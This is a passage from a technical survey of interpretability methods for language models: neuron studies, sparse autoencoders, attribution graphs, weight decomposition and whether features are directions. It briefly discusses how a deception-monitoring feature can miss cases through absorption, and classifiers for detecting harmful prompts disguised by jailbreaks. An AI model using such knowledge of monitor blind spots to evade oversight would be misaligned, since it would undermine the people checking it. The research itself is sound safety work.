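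Tigges and colleagues also traced which earlier neurons activate each neuron and which later ones use its output, and sorted these connections into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. These connections are closer to the evidence Olah's argument requires than a list of texts that activate the neuron, because they include how the network uses the neuron. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

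*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) criticizes the 92.2% figure because the test left out the model's shared expert, a small MLP that processes every token. With the shared expert included, the same rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together reduces this to 12% for the same increase in loss.

They also measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs to stay within a 2.9% increase. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number per token:

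| Model family | Smallest and largest model | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million and 27 billion parameters | 14,000 and 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion and 14 billion | 31,000 and 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion and 7 billion | 45,000 and 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion and 8 billion | 121,000 and 170,000 |

Looking at the 286,000 neurons behind one token in the largest Gemma model would take 79 hours at one second per neuron. Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons because they studied a single choice between two verbs, whereas the loss depends on everything the model uses to predict the next token. So neurons may be clear enough to study one at a time, but a complete account of a single prediction is still far too long to read.

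Some of the clarity may also come from how a mixture-of-experts model sorts its input. In two such models, inneratom-ai found that neurons looked selective only on the tokens the model sent to their expert. When a standard clustering algorithm sorted the same tokens, the neurons looked almost as selective, which suggests that much of the effect comes from sorting. inneratom-ai hasn't run this check on the model Tigges and colleagues studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

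A 2.9% increase in loss is small but not negligible. It is more than twice the gap that Pearce and colleagues measured between bilinear and SwiGLU layers, although those were different models. Average loss is also a poor guide to rare events. If the increase came from many features that each matter in one text in a million, the test wouldn't show that. The SoLU researchers suspected that features were hidden in weak activations.

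In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) makes a related complaint about the texts, arguing that an explanation should predict what a model does in unfamiliar situations. The paper calls for tests on gibberish, attempts to break the model's rules, and puzzles whose rules appear only in the prompt. This seems right if the purpose is to find dangerous behavior. The agents' success at writing texts that activate neurons partly answers the objection, but only for text that people can deliberately write to fit a known description.

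### What a neuron reads and what it writes

A neuron can respond to several things and still have only one effect. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that fires for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic from its inputs, but in both cases it makes the model more likely to output "John". An automatic description of the texts that activate it didn't include the name.

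Every neuron multiplies its activation by one fixed vector, its column of the second matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream. The activation changes only the vector's length, or also reverses its direction if the activation is negative, so a neuron can't add one vector for hackers and a different one for evangelists. Whether that vector contains one concept or several is an open question.

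Shone and Dunlap, who did this work in a fellowship program at Anthropic, found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. To make the model get a fact wrong, they usually had to change many neurons, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact.

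The output vectors were interpreted with the Jacobian lens, an averaged linear approximation that lists the words an activation makes more likely. The lens could miss a second concept if that concept doesn't correspond to a single token, or if it appears in the early layers, where the lens's readings are mostly noise. The 1% therefore applies only to concepts the lens can show. Switching off neurons provides separate evidence that they affect the output, but not that the lens has listed everything they do.

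A neuron can even have the opposite effect to the one we would guess from the texts that activate it. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, compared the input and output weights of neurons in 12 models. "Enrichment" neurons detect a direction and add more of it, while "depletion" neurons detect a direction and reduce it. Enrichment was more common in the early-middle layers, and later layers tended more towards depletion. For example, a depletion neuron that detects a direction for Paris would fire on text about Paris but reduce that direction.

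A neuron with a single effect can still respond to unrelated inputs. If the "John" neuron fires, we know that it promotes "John" but not whether the text is about hacking or the Bible. The output matters most for steering the model, but detecting hacking requires knowing the input. This difference may be why results from different studies seem to conflict. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2026) reports that even the neurons most important for a concept are consistently polysemantic. However, different concepts tend to produce different activation strengths with little overlap, so a value of 2 might indicate one concept and a value of 5 another.

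In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons they had selected without labeled examples. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Adding the neurons' output vectors to the residual stream steered the models about as well as trained methods did. Comparing neurons before and after extra training helped an auditor find behaviors that the training had hidden in a model.

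### Which parts, and whether to have parts

Cammarata presents these results as a reason to study networks directly instead of untangling them first. But studying neurons is also a way of breaking activation vectors into parts. A layer's activation vector is

a₁(1, 0, 0, …) + a₂(0, 1, 0, …) + a₃(0, 0, 1, …) + …

where each a is the value of one neuron. This decomposition is exact, and it needs no training. Someone who describes 16,384 neurons one at a time, instead of describing every pattern they can form, is doing what Olah said reverse-engineering requires. The 2026 studies therefore bear on which parts to use, and leave his reasons for needing parts untouched.

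Using neurons as the parts also doesn't remove the difficulty from the residual stream. The medium-sized model from earlier has more than half a million neurons, and each adds a vector to a stream of 4,096 dimensions. That makes 128 vectors for every dimension, so they can't all be at right angles to each other. For this reason, Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream, but not among the neurons. Linsefors argues that superposition in both places would cause too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably take more resources than the superposition saved. A method for splitting up weights also found fewer active components in MLP layers than there are neurons.

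If Linsefors is right, researchers can use neurons as the parts inside MLP layers but still need another way to read the vectors that pass between layers. They can trace part of the residual stream back to the neurons that wrote it, but attention heads also write to the stream and have no neurons. A head's value vectors can be rotated without changing what the model does, so researchers can't simply treat their coordinates as the parts.

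## Learned parts: sparse dictionaries and weight components

Since 2023, most researchers looking for parts other than neurons have trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, on the activation vectors. A smaller group splits up the weights instead.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder contains a dictionary, a list of directions in activation space that is usually many times longer than the number of dimensions. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a strength for every direction:

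f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

Its decoder multiplies each direction d by its strength and adds up the results:

reconstruction = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here W is a matrix, b and c are lists of constants, and every d has length one. Training starts with random directions and adjusts them, together with the encoder, to reduce

loss = ‖x − reconstruction‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term measures what the reconstruction gets wrong. The second charges for activity, and the number λ sets the price.

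The three directions in a plane from the previous section show why the second term is needed. Suppose the dictionary contains A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87), and the activation vector is (−1, 1.73). This vector is twice B, so the strengths (0, 2, 0) rebuild it perfectly. But A, B and C add up to zero, so adding the same amount to all three strengths doesn't change the result. The strengths (1, 3, 1) give the same vector, and so do infinitely many others. If λ is 0.4, the second term is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for the first set and 0.4 × 5 = 2 for the second. Only this preference for little activity gives us a reason to read the vector as "B" rather than "a lot of B with some A and C".

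This penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate the strengths. Lowering the strength of B from 2 to 1.8, for example, adds 0.04 to the error but reduces the penalty by 0.08. Later designs avoid this. TopK autoencoders keep a fixed number of the largest strengths for each input and set the rest to zero, and JumpReLU autoencoders learn a threshold and set any strength that doesn't exceed it to zero.

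When A and B are both present with strength 1, an encoder that reads off the three directions reports only half of each, and no other choice of encoder weights gives the right strengths for every pair. The encoder would have to report strength 1 for A when A is alone, with B or with C, and these three vectors don't lie on a line. A weighted sum plus a constant can equal 1 at all three only if it equals 1 everywhere, so the autoencoder would also report A when only B is present. Searching separately for the smallest strengths that reproduce each input would get all these cases right.

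Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, preferred the simple encoder anyway, partly because it can process billions of activation vectors. They also worried that a search might be "too strong" and recover features that the model's own layers, which consist of matrices and simple nonlinearities, cannot extract.

### From 512 neurons to thousands of features

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic first tried to train language models in which each neuron represented only one thing. They even trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, but individual neurons still represented several unrelated things.

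They explain this with a model that has a single on-off neuron and sees four equally common kinds of text, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires only for the first kind, the model can predict that kind's token with certainty but must split its probability equally among three tokens the rest of the time. Its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires for the first two kinds, the model always splits its probability equally between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favors the neuron that fires for two kinds of text.

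"Towards Monosemanticity" splits up a trained model's activations without changing the model. It uses a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons, and trains autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 dictionary entries, called features, on 8 billion activation vectors. Most of the analysis concerns a dictionary with 4,096 features. A researcher rated how well explanations of features and neurons fitted different levels of activity, without knowing which he was looking at. The median feature scored 12 out of 14, and the median neuron scored 0.

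One feature responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training text, but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. No single neuron responds specifically to Arabic, and the neuron with the most similar activity responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic, and holding it at its maximum made the model write Arabic text. The autoencoder's training uses no information about what the model does with an activation, so these effects are independent evidence that the model uses the feature.

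The researchers also shuffled the model's weights and trained an autoencoder on the result. Many of its features responded to a single token each, and the researchers couldn't make much sense of the others. In this small model, at least, the interesting features seem to come from training rather than from patterns in the text.

### Errors and splitting

When Bricken and colleagues replaced the layer's activations with the reconstructions, the model kept 79% of the improvement in loss that the layer provides, or 94.5% with their largest dictionary. The remaining few percent may matter more than it seems. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* cites an experiment in which OpenAI researchers trained an autoencoder with 16 million entries on one layer of GPT-4. With the reconstructions in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a version trained with 10% of the compute.

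The error also interferes with experiments. A researcher who changes one strength and inserts the new reconstruction has made two changes, because the insertion also deletes everything the dictionary failed to capture. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, recommend adding only the intended difference to the original activation:

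h′ = h + D(f′ − f)

D is the matrix of dictionary directions, and f and f′ are their strengths before and after the edit. The edit leaves the part of h that the dictionary doesn't explain unchanged.

Larger dictionaries reduce the error, but they can also split a feature into several narrower ones. With 512 entries, Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits. With 4,096 they found three: one fired mainly on letters, one mainly on digits, and one on base64 strings that encode ordinary text, a pattern the researchers didn't recognize at first. With 16,384 they found many more. One of their dictionaries had over a hundred features for the word "the" in different contexts.

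They found this encouraging. Features that split from a common parent have similar directions, so a small dictionary might summarize a large one, and researchers wouldn't need to know the right size in advance. The third base64 feature supports their view, since it marks a real distinction that nobody had thought to look for. But Olah's argument needs a list of parts that one can finish describing, and the loss doesn't determine when splitting should stop. Smith's extreme case, a dictionary with one entry for every example, would even need the fewest active parts.

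Splitting can also make the broader feature miss some cases. The Arabic feature did not fire on several examples of the prefix "al-", and a different feature fired on exactly those examples. This is an example of absorption, in which a specialized feature fires instead of a general one on some of the cases that belong to the general one. An inactive feature therefore doesn't show that the property is absent. Someone who uses a "deception" feature to monitor for deception would need to know about every such exception.

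### Whether the dictionary is the right one

If a network has a definite set of features, two training runs should find the same ones. Bricken and colleagues trained a second transformer that differed only in its random starting point, and trained a separate dictionary on it. For each feature in the first dictionary, they found the feature in the second with the most similar activity. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons, though the Arabic feature had a near-perfect counterpart. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) summarize later work as finding that autoencoders are highly sensitive to their settings and starting points.

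Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were known. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and added up about 20 of them, at varying strengths, to make each artificial activation vector. They trained four popular kinds of autoencoder and set each one to the correct dictionary size and number of active features. In the more realistic version, where some features are much rarer than others, every autoencoder accounted for about 71% of the variation in the vectors. The TopK autoencoder found 43% of the true directions, while the other three found only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones.

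This test was hard because it had twenty active features in 100 dimensions, or one for every five, whereas the autoencoders that the same researchers trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B typically used one for every 14. TopK still found 99.9% of the features when all were equally common, while BatchTopK, a close relative that fixes only the average number of active features, found 3 out of 3,200. But even TopK depends on a good guess about the number of active features, and nobody knows the right number for a language model. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite another artificial test, with 128 features, in which TopK's success rate fell from 98% to 23% when researchers set the number to 50 instead of 20.

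The true features of a real model are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues compared normal autoencoders with restricted ones. Some kept their random initial directions throughout training, some kept a random encoder, and some could move each direction only slightly. The restricted versions scored close to the normal ones on the usual tests. For how well automatic descriptions fitted the features, they scored 0.87 and the normal ones 0.90. For editing facts, they scored 0.73 and the normal ones 0.72.

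"Slightly" understates the change, because directions in the third group could turn by up to 37 degrees. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so a turn of that size can raise a direction's similarity to any target from near zero to 0.6. The result undermines the tests more than the dictionaries, because it shows that a good score doesn't require directions learned from the data.

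Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomized the language model instead of the autoencoder. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread. A separate language model wrote a description of each feature, then used it to judge which highlighted tokens had really activated the feature. For the larger Pythia models, these judgments were about equally accurate whether the weights were trained or random. As a control, the researchers gave every token in the trained model a new random vector each time it occurred, and the scores fell to near chance.

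This control suggests an explanation. A random network still treats the same word in roughly the same way each time, so an autoencoder can find a "Tuesday" feature in it, and "fires on Tuesday" describes that feature very well. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens each feature responds to, and found that features became less tied to single tokens in the later layers of trained models but not of random ones. The dictionaries therefore differed in roughly the way Bricken and colleagues had seen, but the standard score didn't reflect the difference.

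### Tests on practical tasks

Google DeepMind's prediction about classifiers and unfamiliar data turned out to be mostly false. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, where they tried to detect whether a user of Gemma 2 9B intends harm, even if the user disguises the request with a "jailbreak", a text designed to get around the model's refusals. They trained classifiers on about 4,000 prompts and evaluated them on other datasets with jailbreaks that hadn't appeared in training. They expected a classifier that uses only a few dictionary features to ignore accidental patterns in the training data.

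A linear probe on the raw activations scored above 0.999 out of 1 on the new prompts. The best single feature did worse. Classifiers with five or more features nearly matched the probe on familiar prompts but did worse than it on new ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Retraining the autoencoders on chat conversations improved the results, but not enough to match the probe.

The dictionary did help check the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a classifier could have separated the two datasets by punctuation alone. The researchers removed such differences before the comparison, and this also helped the linear probe. They concluded that autoencoders were unlikely to transform the field and moved most of their effort elsewhere.

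Marks, who studies interpretability at Anthropic, replied that the experiment tested the wrong thing. He argued that even if a dictionary split the activations perfectly into concepts people understand, a classifier that uses a few of those concepts might not generalize better than one that uses all the activations. He thinks the result is stronger evidence about whether interpretability helps with this task than about autoencoders. The team partly agreed, and wrote that they had become less sure that even an ideal autoencoder should do better. But they also argued that such a persistent gap suggests their autoencoders had not found the right concept, and that if autoencoders were a big step forward, they should have produced more successes somewhere.

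Marks prefers tasks where someone understands the features and acts on that understanding. His example is a classifier that guesses people's professions from short biographies and has learned to rely on gender. A researcher can read the list of features it uses, pick out the ones about gender and switch them off, without any examples labeled by gender. Almost no other method can do this in principle. In practice, deleting gendered words from the biographies also works well, and Marks acknowledges that this makes the demonstration less impressive.

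Both sides ended up with a modest view of the method. A member of DeepMind's team compared sparse autoencoders to clustering algorithms, which find useful groups in data without revealing its "true" structure. Marks agreed. He had never counted on getting a complete list of features, and thought that people who had should change their minds.

Later work fits this view. A survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues covers a comparison in which researchers tried to make a Llama model answer in a chosen language. A direction computed from the difference between average activations scored 84.5, and the same calculation with dictionary features scored 42.3, though the two versions also used different layers. Lamsiyah and colleagues still see a role for dictionaries in exploration, when researchers don't yet know what to look for. In June 2026, Anthropic described sparse autoencoders as a valuable tool and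 was developing a version that works on averages over whole turns of a conversation.

### Attribution graphs

A dictionary describes what an activation vector contains, but not how the model computed it. To study the computation, researchers use transcoders. A transcoder has the same structure as a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input. Its features can therefore replace the layer's neurons.

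Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced all the MLP layers of a model in this way, using features that read from one layer and can write to every later one. They then froze the attention patterns and the divisors in layer normalisation at the values they have for one prompt. After that, everything between one feature's output and another's input is linear, and the influences add:

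input to feature t = Σ (strength of s) × (weight from s to t) + errors + constant

The sum runs over all active features s in earlier layers. The weight measures how far the direction that s writes extends along the direction that t reads, either directly or after an attention head has moved it from another position. When a head moves it, the weight is the product of an attention weight and an OV circuit described earlier, with features instead of tokens at both ends.

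Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A "Texas" feature has a strength of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to the feature "say Austin", and "say a capital" has a strength of 3 and a weight of 1. If the errors contribute 0.4 and the constant is −1, the input to "say Austin" is

4 × 0.5 + 3 × 1 + 0.4 − 1 = 4.4

"Texas" contributes 2 of this and "say a capital" contributes 3, and neither number depends on the other. The same additivity made linear networks easy to explain. Researchers draw every such influence as an arrow to make an attribution graph, then prune the graph until a person can read it.

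The error terms are the difference between the MLP layers' actual outputs on this prompt and the transcoders' outputs. Including them makes the graph reproduce the model's answer exactly, but nothing in the graph explains where they come from. Without them, the replacement is much less accurate. For an 18-layer model, the replacement using Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder had the same most likely next token as the original on about half of the prompts. Lindsey and colleagues estimated in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, that the graphs gave them a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

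The additivity also holds only for one prompt. On another prompt, different features are active and the heads attend to different positions, so we can't use a graph for Dallas to work out what happens with Denver. Even on the same prompt, removing "Texas" from the real model may activate features that were inactive or change where a head attends, and the frozen graph leaves these effects out. Researchers therefore check a graph by changing features in the original model.

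A successful check can also mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues, which we can reproduce with two coordinates. The first is 1 for French text and −1 for Spanish, but no later layer uses it. The second determines the output language, but it is 0 on all these texts. French has the activation (1, 0) and Spanish has (−1, 0). Suppose a researcher believes that the diagonal (1, 1) represents the language, and replaces the part of the French activation along that diagonal with the Spanish part. This replaces (0.5, 0.5) with (−0.5, −0.5), so the activation becomes (0, −1). The output changes as predicted, but only because the swap changed the second coordinate, which is always 0 when the model processes these texts without intervention.

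### Features of the activations and features of the model

An autoencoder is trained on activation vectors alone. In *Activation Space Interpretability May Be Doomed*, Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025) argue that this is a basic mistake. They distinguish features of the activations, which describe patterns in the vectors, from features of the model, which its later layers use. They claim that a method that looks at one layer in isolation tends to find features of the activations.

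One of their examples resembles Smith's, in which a dictionary lists colored shapes although the network uses colors and shapes separately. With two colors and two shapes, the right and the wrong dictionary both have four entries, but the wrong one needs one active entry per object instead of two. It also has a lower penalty under the original formula. If the color and shape vectors are perpendicular and have length one, their sum has length 1.41, so the penalty is 1.41λ for "blue square" and 2λ for "blue" and "square" together. Preferring sparsity therefore leads to the wrong dictionary here, although it led to the right one for three directions in a plane.

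In another example, ten ReLU neurons approximate x², each contributing one straight piece of the curve. The next matrix reads only the combination that adds up to x². The activations also vary in other ways, because each neuron switches on at a different point, but these variations are a side effect of how the neurons approximate the curve. Training a dictionary on the ten activations does not favor the direction the next matrix reads. With ten neurons, we could find that direction by inspecting the matrix. Chughtai and Bushnaq then imagine a layer in which 40,000 neurons compute 80,000 such functions, with each neuron contributing to several. The dictionary entries would probably look meaningful, since each would relate to some function, but the connections between layers would be tangled.

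Activations can also contain patterns that no later layer uses, because text reflects many regularities in the world and some of them remain in the activations.

The examples are constructed, so they don't show how often real dictionaries go wrong in these ways. Replying to a reader of *Activation Space Interpretability May Be Doomed*, one of the two researchers agreed that it contains no conclusive argument, which is why the title says "may". The Arabic feature, whose effects on the output match the texts that activate it, shows that a dictionary trained on activations can find something the model uses. Another reader defended activations, arguing that weights alone carry no meaning. Even if we knew every weight of a classifier that separates A from B, we couldn't tell whether it is safe without knowing what A and B are.

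Chughtai and Bushnaq suggest giving the methods more information about the computation. Transcoders partly do this, because they must reproduce what a layer does with its input. The more radical suggestion is to decompose the weights, because they encode everything the model does.

### Splitting the weights

Bushnaq and others, first at Apollo Research and then at Goodfire, have developed this idea as parameter decomposition. The current method expresses each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices called subcomponents. Each subcomponent measures how far its input extends along one direction and outputs a second direction scaled by that amount.

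The matrix from the start of the report, with rows (2, 1) and (1, −1), is the sum of two subcomponents. One multiplies (2, 1) by the input's first entry, and the other multiplies (1, −1) by the second entry. For the input (3, 0), the second subcomponent contributes nothing, so we could delete it without changing the output.

There are other ways to split the same matrix. One subcomponent could read the average of the two inputs and write copies of (3, 0), while another reads half their difference and writes copies of (1, 2). Both versions add up to the original matrix. If inputs such as (3, 0) and (0, 2) are typical, the first version needs only one subcomponent at a time. If the inputs are always multiples of (1, 1) or (1, −1), the second version needs only one at a time. So parameter decomposition also relies on data and on a preference for few active parts, but it counts the parts of the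 computation that an input requires.

The method trains a separate network to predict how important each subcomponent is for each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. It then weakens the unimportant subcomponents and compares the model's output with the original. The output must stay the same when these subcomponents are weakened or removed in any combination, because removing them all at once can hide their individual effects. For example, if one subcomponent adds 5 to a token's score and another subtracts 5, removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing only one changes it by 5.

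There are far too many combinations to test them all, and the versions of the method differ mainly in how they deal with this. Attribution-based parameter decomposition, from early 2025, needed too much compute for anything larger than toy models. Stochastic parameter decomposition, from later that year, tries random combinations, and researchers used it on toy models and a single layer of GPT-2. The 2026 version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), also searches for the combinations that do the most damage and trains against them.

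*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* applies VPD to a complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The model has 24 weight matrices, not counting the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back. VPD split these matrices into subcomponents, about 10,000 of which are ever used. An average of 205 matter for any one token. Many have a recognizable role. For instance, one in the second attention layer responds to "it", and another responds to words such as "there" that often come before a form of "to be".

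| What the researchers kept | Loss | Equivalent share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| The important ones, with the others randomly weakened | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only the important ones | 2.94 | 12% |

The last row is the most relevant to a short explanation, because it uses only the subcomponents that the method considers important for each token. With only these, the model predicts text about as well as it did after an eighth of its training. OpenAI's result for GPT-4 was similar, but its autoencoder replaced a single layer, while the subcomponents here replace the whole network. The comparison is rough because the same share of training compute can mean different things for such different models.

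The requirement about combinations holds only when the search for a harmful combination is short. The researchers searched for the most harmful way to weaken the unimportant subcomponents and measured how far the output moved from the original. The difference was 0.8 after 20 search steps and 25 after 160, on a scale where setting every weight to zero gives 67. They argue that a good decomposition shouldn't resist every possible attack, but it is hard to say which subcomponents a token doesn't need if weakening some combination of them can still ruin the prediction.

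VPD's clearest advantage over dictionaries is that its parts don't keep splitting. When the number of available subcomponents was halved, doubled or quadrupled, VPD still used between 6,500 and 7,000 of them. Transcoders used nearly all the features they were given. The requirement about combinations explains the difference. If VPD divided one mechanism into many narrow versions and marked only one as important for each token, the others would still have to be harmless when left on, but together they would write too much, and in the wrong direction.

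VPD also reproduced the model's predictions better than transcoders with the same number of active parts. This comparison gave VPD an advantage, because it trains on the model's final output, while transcoders normally train on the output of each layer. When the methods had matching objectives, VPD no longer did better in every comparison, though it was less tied to its training objective. In a test where a language model had to spot the odd one out among five texts, VPD's subcomponents were about as coherent as transcoder features, once the researchers ignored those of very low importance.

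The method offers something new in attention layers, where most subcomponents span several heads. Studying one head at a time would show only fragments of them. The subcomponents also shorten the tables from the attention-only models. In the second layer, 15 subcomponents produce the queries and 48 produce the keys, so where each head attends at a given distance depends on 15 × 48 = 720 pairs of subcomponents instead of 2.5 billion pairs of tokens. The researchers also used what they had learned to edit the weights by hand, which changed how the model predicts emoticons.

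Some subcomponents still do two unrelated jobs, one when the input extends along their direction and the other when it extends the opposite way, much like the two poles of a neuron. The researchers added a penalty for frequent use to break up such subcomponents, but they aren't confident that it is the best choice. The largest published language models also have about 15,000 times as many parameters as the model they studied, and nobody has shown that the method works near that size.

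Parameter decomposition also splits the activations. Each subcomponent reads one fixed direction from the activation vector, so a list of subcomponents is also a list of directions, chosen because the weights use them. A mechanism that needs two or more dimensions has to be assembled from several subcomponents. The researchers developed a way to group them but rarely used it, because most subcomponents made sense individually.

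## Whether features are encoded as directions

Methods based on neurons, dictionary entries or weight subcomponents all tie each part of an activation vector to a fixed direction. They rely on linear encoding, although they don't need the network's computation to be linear. If a network stores some features in another way, these methods will miss those features or break them into fragments.

### What the hypothesis claims

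*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) divides the linear representation hypothesis into two claims. The first is that every feature lies along a line in activation space. The second is that an activation vector is the sum of a small number of such features. Olah's 2024 version also treats activations as sums of features, but it lets a feature span several dimensions.

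Lee and colleagues adopt Lewis Smith's distinction between the strong claim that all features are directions and the weak claim that some are. A single counterexample refutes the strong claim, but nothing can refute the weak one, because its defenders can always reply that the counterexample isn't among the features they meant.

Lee and colleagues therefore propose testing one feature at a time. We choose a model, a layer, a feature and a collection of texts. The layer represents the feature linearly if there are a matrix W and a constant b for which

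average of loss(Wh + b, y) ≤ ε

Here h is the activation vector, y is the true value of the feature, and ε is the error we accept. Whether the model uses the feature is a separate question.

Whether a feature is encoded as a direction can depend on how we define the feature. In a model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes for "black" and "white" pieces were right only 62% to 75% of the time, while probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99%. Whether a piece is black depends on both whether it is "mine" and whose turn it is, and no direction encodes such a combination, as with "a and b are equal" in an earlier example.

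### Why a network might use directions

The next layer multiplies the activation vector by a matrix, so a neuron can read a feature stored along a direction with one weighted sum. Any other encoding takes extra neurons to decode, like the two that recovered a message from its two shares in an earlier example. According to *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, the number of features can still grow exponentially with the number of neurons when every feature must be linearly readable.

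*How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) studies how training produces such directions, using objects with two properties, shape and color. Subtracting the average activation for red circles from the average for red squares gives a shape vector, and doing the same for blue objects gives another. If shape is encoded as the same direction whatever the color, the two vectors are parallel.

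Apart from a constant, we can write the average activation for each kind of object as

s·S + c·C + sc·I

where s is 1 for squares and −1 for circles, c is 1 for red and −1 for blue, and the vectors S, C and I are at right angles. The shape vector is 2(S + I) for red objects and 2(S − I) for blue ones. If ν is the squared length of I divided by that of S, the cosine of the angle between them is (1 − ν)/(1 + ν). When I is half as long as S, ν is 0.25 and the cosine is 0.6.

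For a two-layer linear network, Yang and colleagues proved that training ends with a cosine of

(1 − √(νₓν_y)) / (1 + √(νₓν_y))

where νₓ and ν_y are the same ratio for the inputs and for the outputs the network has to learn. If νₓ is 1, the shape vectors in the input are perpendicular. With a ν_y of 0.25, training raises their cosine from 0 to 0.33. If the network has to output shape and color separately, ν_y is 0 and the vectors become parallel whatever the inputs look like.

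The proof assumes symmetric data and an output layer that is always at its optimum. In an experiment with an image network, the cosine leveled off well below 1. Yang and colleagues proved that, in very wide networks, the two nonlinearities they studied make the shape vectors less parallel. They found evidence of this effect in the image model DINOv3 and the language model Gemma 4. Their theory gives a reason to expect that features are encoded approximately as directions, with some interaction left over.

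It also doesn't explain which features get directions in a real language model. Lee and colleagues point out that several earlier proofs apply only to the last layer, whereas experiments usually find the clearest directions in the middle layers. They also cite a study of two models in which relations were linear when their terms often appeared together in the training data, such as country and capital, but not when they appeared together less often, such as company and CEO.

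### Days of the week

Engels and colleagues looked for features that need more than one dimension. They grouped the dictionary entries of sparse autoencoders by how similar their directions were, then plotted the activations each group reconstructed. In one group from GPT-2, the days of the week formed a circle in calendar order. Other groups showed the same pattern for months and for years of the twentieth century.

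They count a feature as irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into two parts that are statistically independent or never occur together. On a perfect circle with Monday at (1, 0), Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday is at (0.62, −0.78). The first coordinate is the same for Tuesday and Sunday, so identifying the day takes both coordinates. The two aren't independent, because the value of the first limits what the second can be. Moving two days ahead also takes both coordinates, because it turns the point by 103 degrees, which makes the new first coordinate −0.22 times the old first minus 0.97 times the old second.

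To test whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They moved the activation at "Monday" to another day's point on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation vector. Mistral answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions correctly and Llama answered 29, though both did much better on months. GPT-2 also has the circle, but it answered 8 of the 49 correctly, about as many as it would by guessing.

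The circle contradicts the claim that every feature is one-dimensional. It fits Olah's broader version of the claim, as Engels and colleagues acknowledge, because it lies in a plane that a matrix can extract from the activations.

The circle of weekdays may not be continuous, however. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moves the activation slightly towards Sunday, which suggested that positions between days represent times of day. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found the same shifts in Llama 3.1 8B, but clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases about the weather caused shifts of similar size. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while a step of the same length along a direction outside the circle's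 plane changed it by one to two hours.

When a sentence was uncertain about the day, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation moved from one day straight toward the center of the circle, rather than into the gap between days. When Gupta and colleagues moved an early activation around the circle at constant speed, the model's later behavior changed slowly near each day and quickly between days.

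These results make the weekdays a weaker counterexample to the claim that each feature is a single direction. We could describe them as seven mutually exclusive features, with the distance from the center as the model's confidence. But a list of seven features would leave out the calendar order. Days are also discrete, so the result may not carry over to a continuous feature like color, as Gupta and colleagues note.

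### Storing a sequence by size

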